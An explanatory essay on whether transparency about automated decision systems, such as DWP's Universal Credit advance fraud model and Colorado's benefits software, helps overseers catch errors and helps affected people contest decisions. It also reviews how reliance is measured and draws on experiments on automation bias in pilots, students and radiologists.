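# Transparency, human oversight and automation bias in automated decisions

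## What transparency is expected to do

Transparency about automated decisions means telling people that a computer system was involved in a decision, how the system works, or why it produced a particular result. An automated decision is one that a system makes about a person, or that an official makes on the system's recommendation. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, and welfare offices use them to flag claims that look fraudulent. Many laws and policies are based on the assumption that this information protects people. Officials who know how the system works are expected to catch its mistakes and avoid relying on it too much, and people who know how it reached a decision are expected to be able to challenge it.

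### A refused advance

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance to cover bills in the meantime. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

Before DWP pays a Universal Credit advance, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, requests that the model rates as high risk go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk score and is not told that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in control cases. According to a fairness assessment with the same title, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*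 (2025), some of these are requests the model rated as low risk, which lets the department look for fraud that the model missed.

Over three years, Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. Trendall (2026) reported the figure in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, citing a letter from the department's most senior official. Suppose one of those requests came from an honest claimant. In its privacy policy, the *Personal information charter*, DWP tells her that it uses artificial intelligence to help detect fraud, but not to replace human judgement in denying a payment. If she disagrees with the refusal, she can ask the office to look again.

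It should be clearer whether a claimant can take the decision any further after a reconsideration. In the transparency record, DWP states that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard". But according to *How do I challenge a Universal Credit advance decision?*, a guide by the charity Turn2us last reviewed in February 2026, the claimant has no right of appeal at that stage. Hinds (2017), the minister responsible, told Parliament the same in *Universal Credit*, explaining that advances are too urgent for an independent tribunal. In the record, "appealed" most likely refers to the internal reconsideration.

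DWP maintains that the model makes no automated decisions, since a person makes each decision. The broader definition still fits, though a little loosely, because the employee decides a case that the model selected.

### Two groups of users, three kinds of disclosure

In writing on transparency, the word "users" often covers both the employee and the claimant. The employee is an overseer, whose job is to check a system's output and who can, at least formally, reject it. The claimant is the affected person, whose money, job, health or rights the decision affects. Two other roles are the provider, which builds or sells the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. DWP is both provider and deployer of the advances model.

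Overseers and claimants need different things from a disclosure. An overseer handles many cases and may notice patterns in the system's mistakes, but knows each claimant only through a file. The claimant sees a single decision, but she knows things about it that aren't in any file, such as why she changed address twice last year. A table of error rates might help the overseer decide how closely to check the system's decisions, but it gives the claimant almost nothing to use in a letter contesting hers.

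Disclosure here means any information that someone provides about a system or a decision, whether or not anyone reads or understands it. The DWP case contains two kinds. The passage on artificial intelligence in the privacy policy is a notice, which tells people that the department uses such systems. The transparency record and the fairness assessment are documentation, which covers what a system can do and where it falls short. A reader can learn from the fairness assessment that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, although staff refused flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. The disparity was greater for people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, while staff refused their flagged requests only 58% as often.

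Documentation can also leave out a lot. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields in the transparency record, and DWP says the missing details could help fraudsters. The department is now testing another model, which picks existing claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of its criteria will also stay confidential.

To learn why the model flagged *her* request, the claimant needs an explanation, which is a disclosure about one output. Notices and documentation don't tell her this. Amsterdam tried providing explanations in a 2023 pilot of Smart Check, an algorithm that helped caseworkers decide which benefit applications to investigate. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in a public register that the algorithm showed which data had led to a flag. A flag did not reject anyone automatically, but investigators could demand bank statements,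 summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, according to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

An explanation can list the inputs that counted most, as Smart Check did. It can also give reasons in words, show similar past cases, or name a change that would have altered the result ("with a tenancy agreement on file, the system would not have flagged this request"). Rotterdam's former welfare model shows why documentation cannot replace such explanations. Lighthouse Reports found that the model turned 315 inputs into a risk score between 0 and 1, and that the city referred the top 10 percent for investigation. Someone who had studied all 315 inputs would know a lot about the system but not which inputs had affected her own score.

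Amsterdam and the DWP both want a careful official at the end of the process, but they disagree about what that official should know. Amsterdam showed its caseworkers why a case had been flagged, while the DWP doesn't tell its employees that a case was flagged, to guard against human bias.

### Oversight, automation bias and contestation

Human oversight means that somebody has the job of watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. In their account, a person can step in only if they understand that something needs doing and have enough control to do it.

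They also distinguish oversight of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which people watch a system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. DWP has both. The employee rules on one request at a time, while analysts using a year of data found the mismatch among older claimants, and the department decided to retrain the model. An employee handling referrals one at a time, without knowing which came from the model, could hardly have spotted the mismatch.

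Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when better evidence is available. An official shows automation bias by refusing a claimant an advance because the risk score is high, despite having payslips on the desk that would clear the claimant. A colleague who studies the same payslips, misreads them and also refuses the advance has made a different kind of mistake, though the outcome for the claimant is the same.

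Contestation is a challenge by the affected person that can lead to a corrected or reversed decision. The second look at a refused advance counts as contestation if the official who takes it can overturn the refusal. A feedback form doesn't count if nobody with that power reads it.

### Counting reliance

Most experiments on how people treat automated advice use the judge–advisor framework, in which the system advises and the person makes the final decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how this lets researchers treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting advice. The advice may itself be right or wrong, which makes four cases.

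In an imaginary welfare office, unlike at DWP, staff see the system's recommendation to approve or refuse a claim. The system makes 100 recommendations, and someone later finds out the truth about every claim.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed it | 72 | 12 |
| Staff rejected it | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, here 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject, here 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. Dividing the 12 by all 100 decisions would give only 12 percent and obscure the fact that this office let through more than half of the mistakes it was there to stop.

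Appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. Studies need to measure both, because an official who rejects all advice has no overreliance but 100 percent underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 13 measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance.

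It is tempting to use a simpler number, the rate at which staff agree with the system. In the imaginary office that rate is 84 percent, and it measures neither error. Write *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance. The number of recommendations that staff follow is

80 × (1 − *u*) + 20 × *o* = 84,

which simplifies to *o* = 0.2 + 4*u*. That is one equation with two unknowns, so many offices fit it. Staff who accept all the right advice and only 4 of the 20 wrong recommendations agree with the system 84 percent of the time and decide 96 cases correctly. Staff who swallow all 20 wrong recommendations and reject 16 right ones also agree 84 percent of the time, and get 64 cases right. High agreement might mean that the system is good, that the staff are good at sorting its advice, or that they have stopped looking. Raees and Papangelis make the same complaint about switching rates, which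 record how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice.

Deployers do judge models by whether staff agree with them. In its fairness assessment, DWP counts a flagged request as a "correct referral" if the employee then refuses it, and its statement that the model is about three times as effective as a random control sample depends on that count. The review is blind, so staff cannot be deferring to the model's score. But if an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the refusal still counts as a success for the model. DWP also built the model from the outcomes of past advances. If those outcomes include earlier refusals by staff, the model may have learned the staff's errors, and the two could agree and both be wrong.

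The four-case table does not record what the person would have decided without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a finer scheme that starts from the person's first answer and counts overreliance only when someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice. Someone who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after receiving matching advice is counted as overreliant in the table but not in the finer scheme. The same experiment can therefore produce quite different overreliance figures under the two schemes.

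The two errors, rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice, are also not always equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) notes that a community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Rejecting the answer is the safer error there because the ordinary standard of care is still available. With a fraud flag, neither error is safe, since following a mistaken flag may leave an honest claimant without rent money, and rejecting a correct one means the department pays a fraudster.

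### The claim as two chains

With these terms, the assumption behind transparency rules comes apart into two sequences, one for each group of users:

- Overseer: disclosure → comprehension → error detection → intervention.
- Affected person: disclosure → comprehension → challenge → correction.

Comprehension means being able to correctly predict or infer things about the system after a disclosure, not just feeling informed. For example, an overseer who knows that a fraud model over-flags people in their late fifties would expect more false alarms in that group. The overseer must then recognise a false alarm in the file at hand, and have the time and authority to overrule it.

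A claimant first has to learn that an automated system was involved. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people need to know this to exercise their rights. The claimant then has to work out what may have gone wrong, raise it with someone, and reach an official who will change the decision if the claimant is right.

If each step depends on the one before, losses multiply. Suppose the overseers in the imaginary office receive a disclosure about all 20 wrong recommendations. They understand it well enough in 80 percent of those cases, spot the error in half of the cases they understand, and can act on three quarters of the errors they spot. They then correct 6 of the 20. Perfect comprehension would raise that to 7.5 on average, and perfect detection to 12. A better disclosure may help very little if the weak point is a later step, and experiments on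 explanations have had mixed results.

This arithmetic also assumes that overseers must understand a disclosure about the system before they can catch an error. DWP's procedure is an exception, since its employees are supposed to clear wrongly flagged claimants without knowing that a model flagged them.

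## Whether oversight and contestation require understanding

Much writing on oversight assumes, contrary to DWP's practice, that people cannot correct a system they do not understand. For an overseer, the argument goes like this:

1. To correct an error deliberately, the overseer must recognise it.
2. To recognise it, the overseer needs some grasp of what the system does.
3. An opaque system gives the overseer no such grasp.
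4. Therefore opacity defeats oversight.

The claim that overseers must recognize errors to correct them is hard to dispute. An overseer who rejects one in five recommendations at random will fix some errors by luck, but will also overturn good decisions. However, the phrase "some grasp" is vague, and could mean anything from knowing how the software computes its output to having a rough idea of when it goes wrong.

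Citron (2008) made an early version of the argument in *Technological Due Process*, about the US government's "No Fly" program, which matches airline passengers against data on suspected terrorists. She wrote that even the program's administrators could not follow the basis of its inferences. She concluded that a traveller without access to the program's logic "cannot meaningfully challenge" a decision. She argued that the lack of reasons also makes staff more inclined to trust the computer, which leaves human oversight ineffective.

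Her fullest example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer, using income limits that had no basis in law. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but hundreds of thousands of wrong ones still went out. The system kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each decision), so workers could not check individual cases for errors.

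Colorado fits the argument less well than it first seems to. Citron also reports that workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and that officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. So staff recognised many errors without seeing the code, presumably because they knew the benefit rules. They could not fix the coded rules, and the programmers who could took a long time. Citron attributes much of the failure to workers' trust in computers, but the workarounds suggest that workers' lack of power to change the system mattered too.

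### Answering reasons never given

For an affected person, the argument starts from due process, the legal principle that the state must give people notice and a fair hearing before taking away something they are entitled to. A hearing is useful only if the person knows the case against them well enough to answer it. Citron explains that adequate notice therefore has to cover the issues, the evidence and how the agency decides. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) similarly argues that explanations give people a basis for contesting decisions.

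Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who has lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the streets. The system does not classify her as homeless, which may reduce her food stamps, and the caseworker adopts the result. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister. The programmers may have written a rule, contrary to federal policy, that people who stay with relatives are not homeless. Or the result may have depended on the caseworker's answer when the system asked whether the woman was a "beggar", a question no federal or state policy called for. She can answer a factual mistake with a statement from her sister, but she needs a legal argument to challenge an unlawful rule.

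In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulating whole systems. They distinguish four basic forms of this right, based on whether it relies on fixed rules or looser standards and whether it emphasises procedure or establishes substantive rights. With a purely procedural right, the woman in Colorado could get a hearing but still be unable to say anything useful at it.

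Her problem is also narrower than opacity in general, because she only needs to know which of three things went wrong. She could learn that from a sentence or two in a letter, without seeing any source code.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what an overseer needs besides knowledge. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

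- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Someone so bored by watching a fleet of self-driving cars that their mind wanders has lost it.
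- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly. A racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has the wrong ones.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They therefore sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an official who lacks any of the three conditions is not morally responsible for the harm, even if their title is "responsible officer".

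Transparency serves only epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which of the four conditions each one usually affects. They mark only epistemic access for "system understandability", which includes explanations, logs and tools for asking what-if questions, whereas training can help with all four conditions. Epistemic access is itself affected by 14 of the 16 factors, including expertise in the subject, exhaustion and time pressure, so a good explanation may do little for an official who is exhausted and rushed.

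### Catching errors without knowing the mechanism

An overseer with independent evidence can work out the right answer and compare it with the system's, so it hardly matters how the system reached its answer. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, created a similar situation in four workshops, where psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants received sample solutions, two exercises with 41 student answers each, and the points the AI had awarded. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

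Participants often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They responded more positively to looking for undeserved points with the AI's strengths and weaknesses in mind, and they wanted more insight into how it decided. The workshops explored what overseers need from an interface, so they don't establish which approach catches more errors. They do suggest that when independent evidence exists, understanding the AI helps people decide where to look first. It might also keep them interested in the job. If so, Sterz and colleagues separate understanding from intentions a little too sharply.

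An overseer cannot check many decisions against a known correct answer. For example, nobody learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, so the overseer can only weigh the evidence for and against the refusal.

A known error rate is another possible substitute for understanding. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine often fails to meet the demand that a system justify its recommendations by the principles of its field. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies mood. London, as quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*, says that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine", and that rigorous testing is a more reliable guide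 than theory. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less anyone needs to explain it.

London's argument is more convincing about choosing a tool than about overseeing one. Suppose a system answers yes or no and is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If doctors alone do worse, that figure is a good reason to use the system. But an overseer who knows only that figure should accept every output, because overruling one at random would replace a right answer with a wrong one nine times out of ten. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, overruling helps only where the system is wrong more than half the time. The overall error rate therefore doesn't help the overseer correct mistakes, but error rates for particular kinds of cases might. For example, an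 overseer who learns that the system misreads 60 percent of scans from one old machine can overrule it on those scans, or at least order a second test.

Error rates also go out of date. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets London's view beside the rebuttal that drugs and models generalise differently. Doctors often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can perform much worse at another hospital in the same city because the data there are different. An overseer relying on the old error rate would have no warning of the change. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with drugs and instead compares models to radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because users must know something of a machine's inner workings to control the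 ways it can fail. This is a fair point, but it supports teaching staff how a machine fails rather than explaining every image to them.

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes having AI systems build an entire mobile application without needing to read the programming language it was written in. He tested whether each task in the specification could be carried out, looked at screenshots and read the systems' reasons for their choices. When some text was too small, he explained that people had to be able to read that screen at a glance, and the systems could then apply that principle to later choices. He could verify reasons that concerned the app's purpose, but he could only read and question reasons about the code. This is one practitioner's account of his own project, with no comparison case. A security flaw that left every screen working could have passed all of his checks.

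### Contesting without knowing the mechanism

Affected people can also sometimes contest a decision without understanding how the system reached it. If a lender's file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to show that the judgment isn't hers. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One is evidence of a factual error like this, if correcting it would change the result. Another is evidence that the system didn't use and that outweighs what it did use, such as dated drafts from a student whose work was flagged by software as cheating.

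The remaining kind, predictive multiplicity, is less familiar. Developers could usually have trained many equally accurate models on the same data, and these models may disagree about a particular person. If 70 of 100 such models reject a loan applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision she deserves. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her, assuming the facts in her file are correct. She can use that number without knowing how any of the models works, as long as the lender has no good reason to prefer the one it chose.

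All of this evidence depends on disclosure. The applicant has to learn what the lender's file contains, and only someone with access to the data and the training process can produce the other 99 models. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see what information about them was used, learn how much comparable models disagree about their case, and try out alternative inputs.

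Court cases are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In 58 of the resolved cases, the challengers could see outputs or infer patterns but had no access to the inputs or the logic, and 56 of those challenges succeeded. In one, iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 after the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law showed from patterns in the outputs that the company's hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. But Stewart coded every case himself, and in borderline ones he counted challengers as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim. People who can do that probably have better cases.

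### The understanding that remains necessary

The argument that oversight requires understanding therefore needs a weaker premise, that an overseer can recognise an error only with independent evidence about the case or knowledge of where the system tends to fail. This premise seems right, but it does not imply that oversight of an opaque system will fail, because a deployer can measure and publish the failures of a system that nobody can explain.

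The understanding still needed is closer to what *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* calls "functional understanding", which the article holds that even approximate explanations can improve. In the cases above, this is a working knowledge of what the system is for, what a good answer looks like and which cases to be suspicious of. Sterz and colleagues also allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their aims. Someone with neither evidence nor functional understanding can oversee or contest very little. Yet, as Lumbroso observes, someone who understands nothing about an output can still fully satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection.

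An affected person needs at least to know that an automated decision was made and that they may challenge it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) gives transparency this role. The person also needs to know the facts the decision relied on and the standard it applied. If the facts are right but the rule is wrong, as may have happened to the woman in Colorado, someone has to examine the rule itself, but that could be her lawyer or a hearing officer.

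Another argument for giving reasons doesn't depend on catching errors. In reply to London, *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. On that view, a patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else is owed an explanation, even if the system chose correctly.

### From understanding to correction

Understanding a decision also may not be enough to challenge it. Stewart writes that someone who learns that "your risk score was 0.73" understands the decision in a sense, but can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence. An explanation addresses only the obstacle of not knowing why the decision was made. He lists four others: having no evidence to test the explanation against, having nowhere to take the evidence, facing a reviewer who applies no clear standard, and winning a challenge that changes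 nothing.

Among the resolved cases in Stewart's collection, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart doesn't claim that access causes success. He warns that selection almost certainly accounts for much of the gap, since cases that reach a court or regulator are unusual. In six cases against online platforms, challengers lost despite full access to the evidence, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability.

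Standard technical explanations may not give people good grounds for a challenge. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This seems absurd, and she might reasonably conclude that the model is broken. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when such an intuition is correct, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is inaccurate for some cases close to hers. The decision about her may still be right. Since most models are wrong in some cases, the lender has little reason to change its decision.

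For overseers, losses multiply between disclosure and correction, as they did in the imaginary welfare office. Say, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of overseers read a disclosure, 60 percent of those understand it, 50 percent of those spot a given error, and 80 percent of those act on it. The share of errors corrected is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.216,

or about 22 percent.

Like the earlier sum, this one gives no credit to overseers who catch errors some other way. A fairer version lets them try. Let *r* be the share who read and understand the disclosure (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), *d*₁ the chance that they spot an error, *d*₀ the chance that everyone else spots it from the case file alone, and *a* the chance of acting on an error once spotted. Then

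share corrected = *a* × [*r* × *d*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *d*₀].

If *d*₀ is 30 percent, overseers correct about 33 percent of errors. They would have corrected 24 percent without any disclosure, so the disclosure adds about 9 percentage points. In general, it adds *a* × *r* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀). This is zero if the overseer has no authority, however clear the disclosure is. It is also zero if people understand an explanation perfectly but it doesn't help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. If an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive, *d*₁ falls below *d*₀ and the disclosure does harm.

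### Auditors, courts and journalists

A defender of transparency can reply that the calculation leaves out auditors, courts and journalists, who also use disclosures and can prompt a correction that reaches every case at once. This kind of oversight does not require a patient or claimant to understand anything. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should be able to challenge their scores. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of oversight that enforces legal and contractual duties, in which a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require that a model be retrained.

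The reply is a good one when the fault is in a rule. A programmer who deletes Colorado's cancer rule helps many more patients than a caseworker who gets around it for one. But outsiders can also know about an error and be unable to correct it. According to Citron, a Denver newspaper wrote about the cancer rule in May 2005, and the state did not fix it until March 2007.

Findings about a whole system also don't settle individual cases. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that varied with the defendant's race. The state did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so only a later statistical study revealed the pattern. A defendant who reads that study still can't tell whether race affected his own sentence.

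Auditors may still need individuals to challenge decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. If nobody tells the woman in Colorado why the computer doesn't count her as homeless, she is less likely to complain about the rule, and an auditor is less likely to hear of it.

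## How automation bias works and how it is measured

An overseer can have the evidence needed to catch an error, and a fair idea of where the system tends to fail, and still go along with the error. Psychologists first studied this in aircraft cockpits, where pilots sometimes followed a computer's wrong output even though working instruments contradicted it. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an official overlooks a forged tenancy agreement because no flag appeared. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it, such as refusing an honest claimant because of a mistaken flag.

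### A flight simulator with an imperfect assistant

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a waypoint. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

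The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 percent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), and almost a quarter followed all six.

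The result on omissions is convincing because general carelessness would have affected the unaided group too. The commission figure cannot be checked against that group, because people without an aid have no wrong instructions to follow.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Its correct prompts added about 11 correct responses, and its failures took away about 6. If the students with the aid had caught all twelve failures, they would have scored 95. Automation bias therefore removed more than half of the aid's benefit.

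The overreliance rate measures errors of commission, but it includes errors of omission only if researchers count the system's silence as advice that nothing is wrong. An experiment that shows people a recommendation for every case can't measure how often they would miss a problem the system did not mention.

### Why people stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She noted that even a motivated person cannot closely watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Someone who rarely does the task by hand also loses the skill needed to take over.

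Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found some evidence that using an automated aid can weaken manual skill. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, 42 of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. One version of the aid also carried out the corrective steps once the student confirmed its diagnosis. When the researchers took the aids away, students who had used that version became slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand, while the other aided students improved with practice. Skill at diagnosing faults did not decline in any group.

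One explanation for the lack of checking is that other tasks compete for people's attention. After reviewing earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that people neglect an automated task when they have other tasks to do by hand at the same time. Skitka's students had to work the joystick constantly, so they had reason to leave the gauges to the aid. However, the students with the aid did not track the target measurably better than those without it and found the work just as difficult, so any attention they moved from the gauges to the joystick gained them little.

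People may also rely on automation to save effort. In the trade magazine article *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000), Skitka said that people like to take shortcuts and that a computer makes doing so more appealing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explains this more sympathetically, saying that people have limited time and mental capacity and fall back on a system's output when a task demands more than they can spare.

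If so, people should check less when checking takes more effort. In the space capsule experiment, students opened 97.6 percent of the readings they needed when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1 percent when they needed three or four. For the hardest diagnoses, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened, they opened 91.1 percent. These differences are small, but the students had trained for the task and knew that researchers were watching. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites an earlier review that reached the same conclusion. A caseworker can check a date of birth at a glance, but she may need to make several phone calls to find out whether two people live together.

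A reliable record also builds trust, and people have less reason to check a system that has always been right. Manzey and colleagues tested this with another 88 students, all of whom saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of them had also seen it fail at the start. Only 2 of those 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen a failure. The length of the good record made no significant difference. Five of the 44 students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row just before the final failure followed the wrong one, compared with six of the 44 who had seen only five in a row. Trust ratings did rise with experience, so they may not predict well whether people will catch an error.

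*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the author's own experiments with AI assistance. Systems that gave people direct answers were associated with more reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were later worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Finally, people may feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine. After the flights, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). But the students answered after making their errors, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

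If shared responsibility weakens checking, adding a second person might not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone, and found that pairs were just as likely to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. However, the co-pilot in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which weakens the result as evidence against second reviewers. In the same experiment, training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. One possible reason is that trained people can remember to check when they see an instruction, but have no such prompt when the system fails to announce an event.

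### Looking without seeing

Researchers disagree about whether automation bias is the same thing as complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. On one view they are separate problems, because a complacent overseer doesn't look at the evidence, while a biased one looks at it but gives the system's output too much weight. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Romeo and Conti report that the literature is still divided, and use the terms interchangeably themselves.

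The software in the space-capsule experiments recorded which readings each student opened. When the aid in the earlier experiment made its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. Of the 14 students without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Failing to look at the evidence does not fully explain the errors, because 11 of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it continued at their normal pace.

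In the later experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each student decided and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened everything but could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one student knew what the contradictory readings were and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

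This favours Parasuraman and Manzey's account, at least for this task, since nearly all of the students who went wrong had failed to take in the evidence and only one had clearly seen it and set it aside. But eleven is a small number of students, and someone who has just made a mistake may misremember the evidence. A number on a dial is also easier to overlook than a letter from a claimant's landlord.

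A deployer's log showing that an official opened every document in a file before approving a refusal rules out the simplest kind of complacency, but the 11 students who had opened every reading would have passed the same test. The time people spent on contradictory evidence was more revealing in this experiment, but a deployer can measure that time only if it already knows which cases contained an error.

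### What expertise protects against

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire, none of which supported the warning. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the warning message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

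In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
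|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the system's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. They were also less influenced by suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy only while the system was working well would conclude that it could replace senior radiologists with junior ones and lose little accuracy.

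Dratsch and colleagues do not report how the radiologists rated the images without any suggestion. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, some of the drop was not caused by automation bias.

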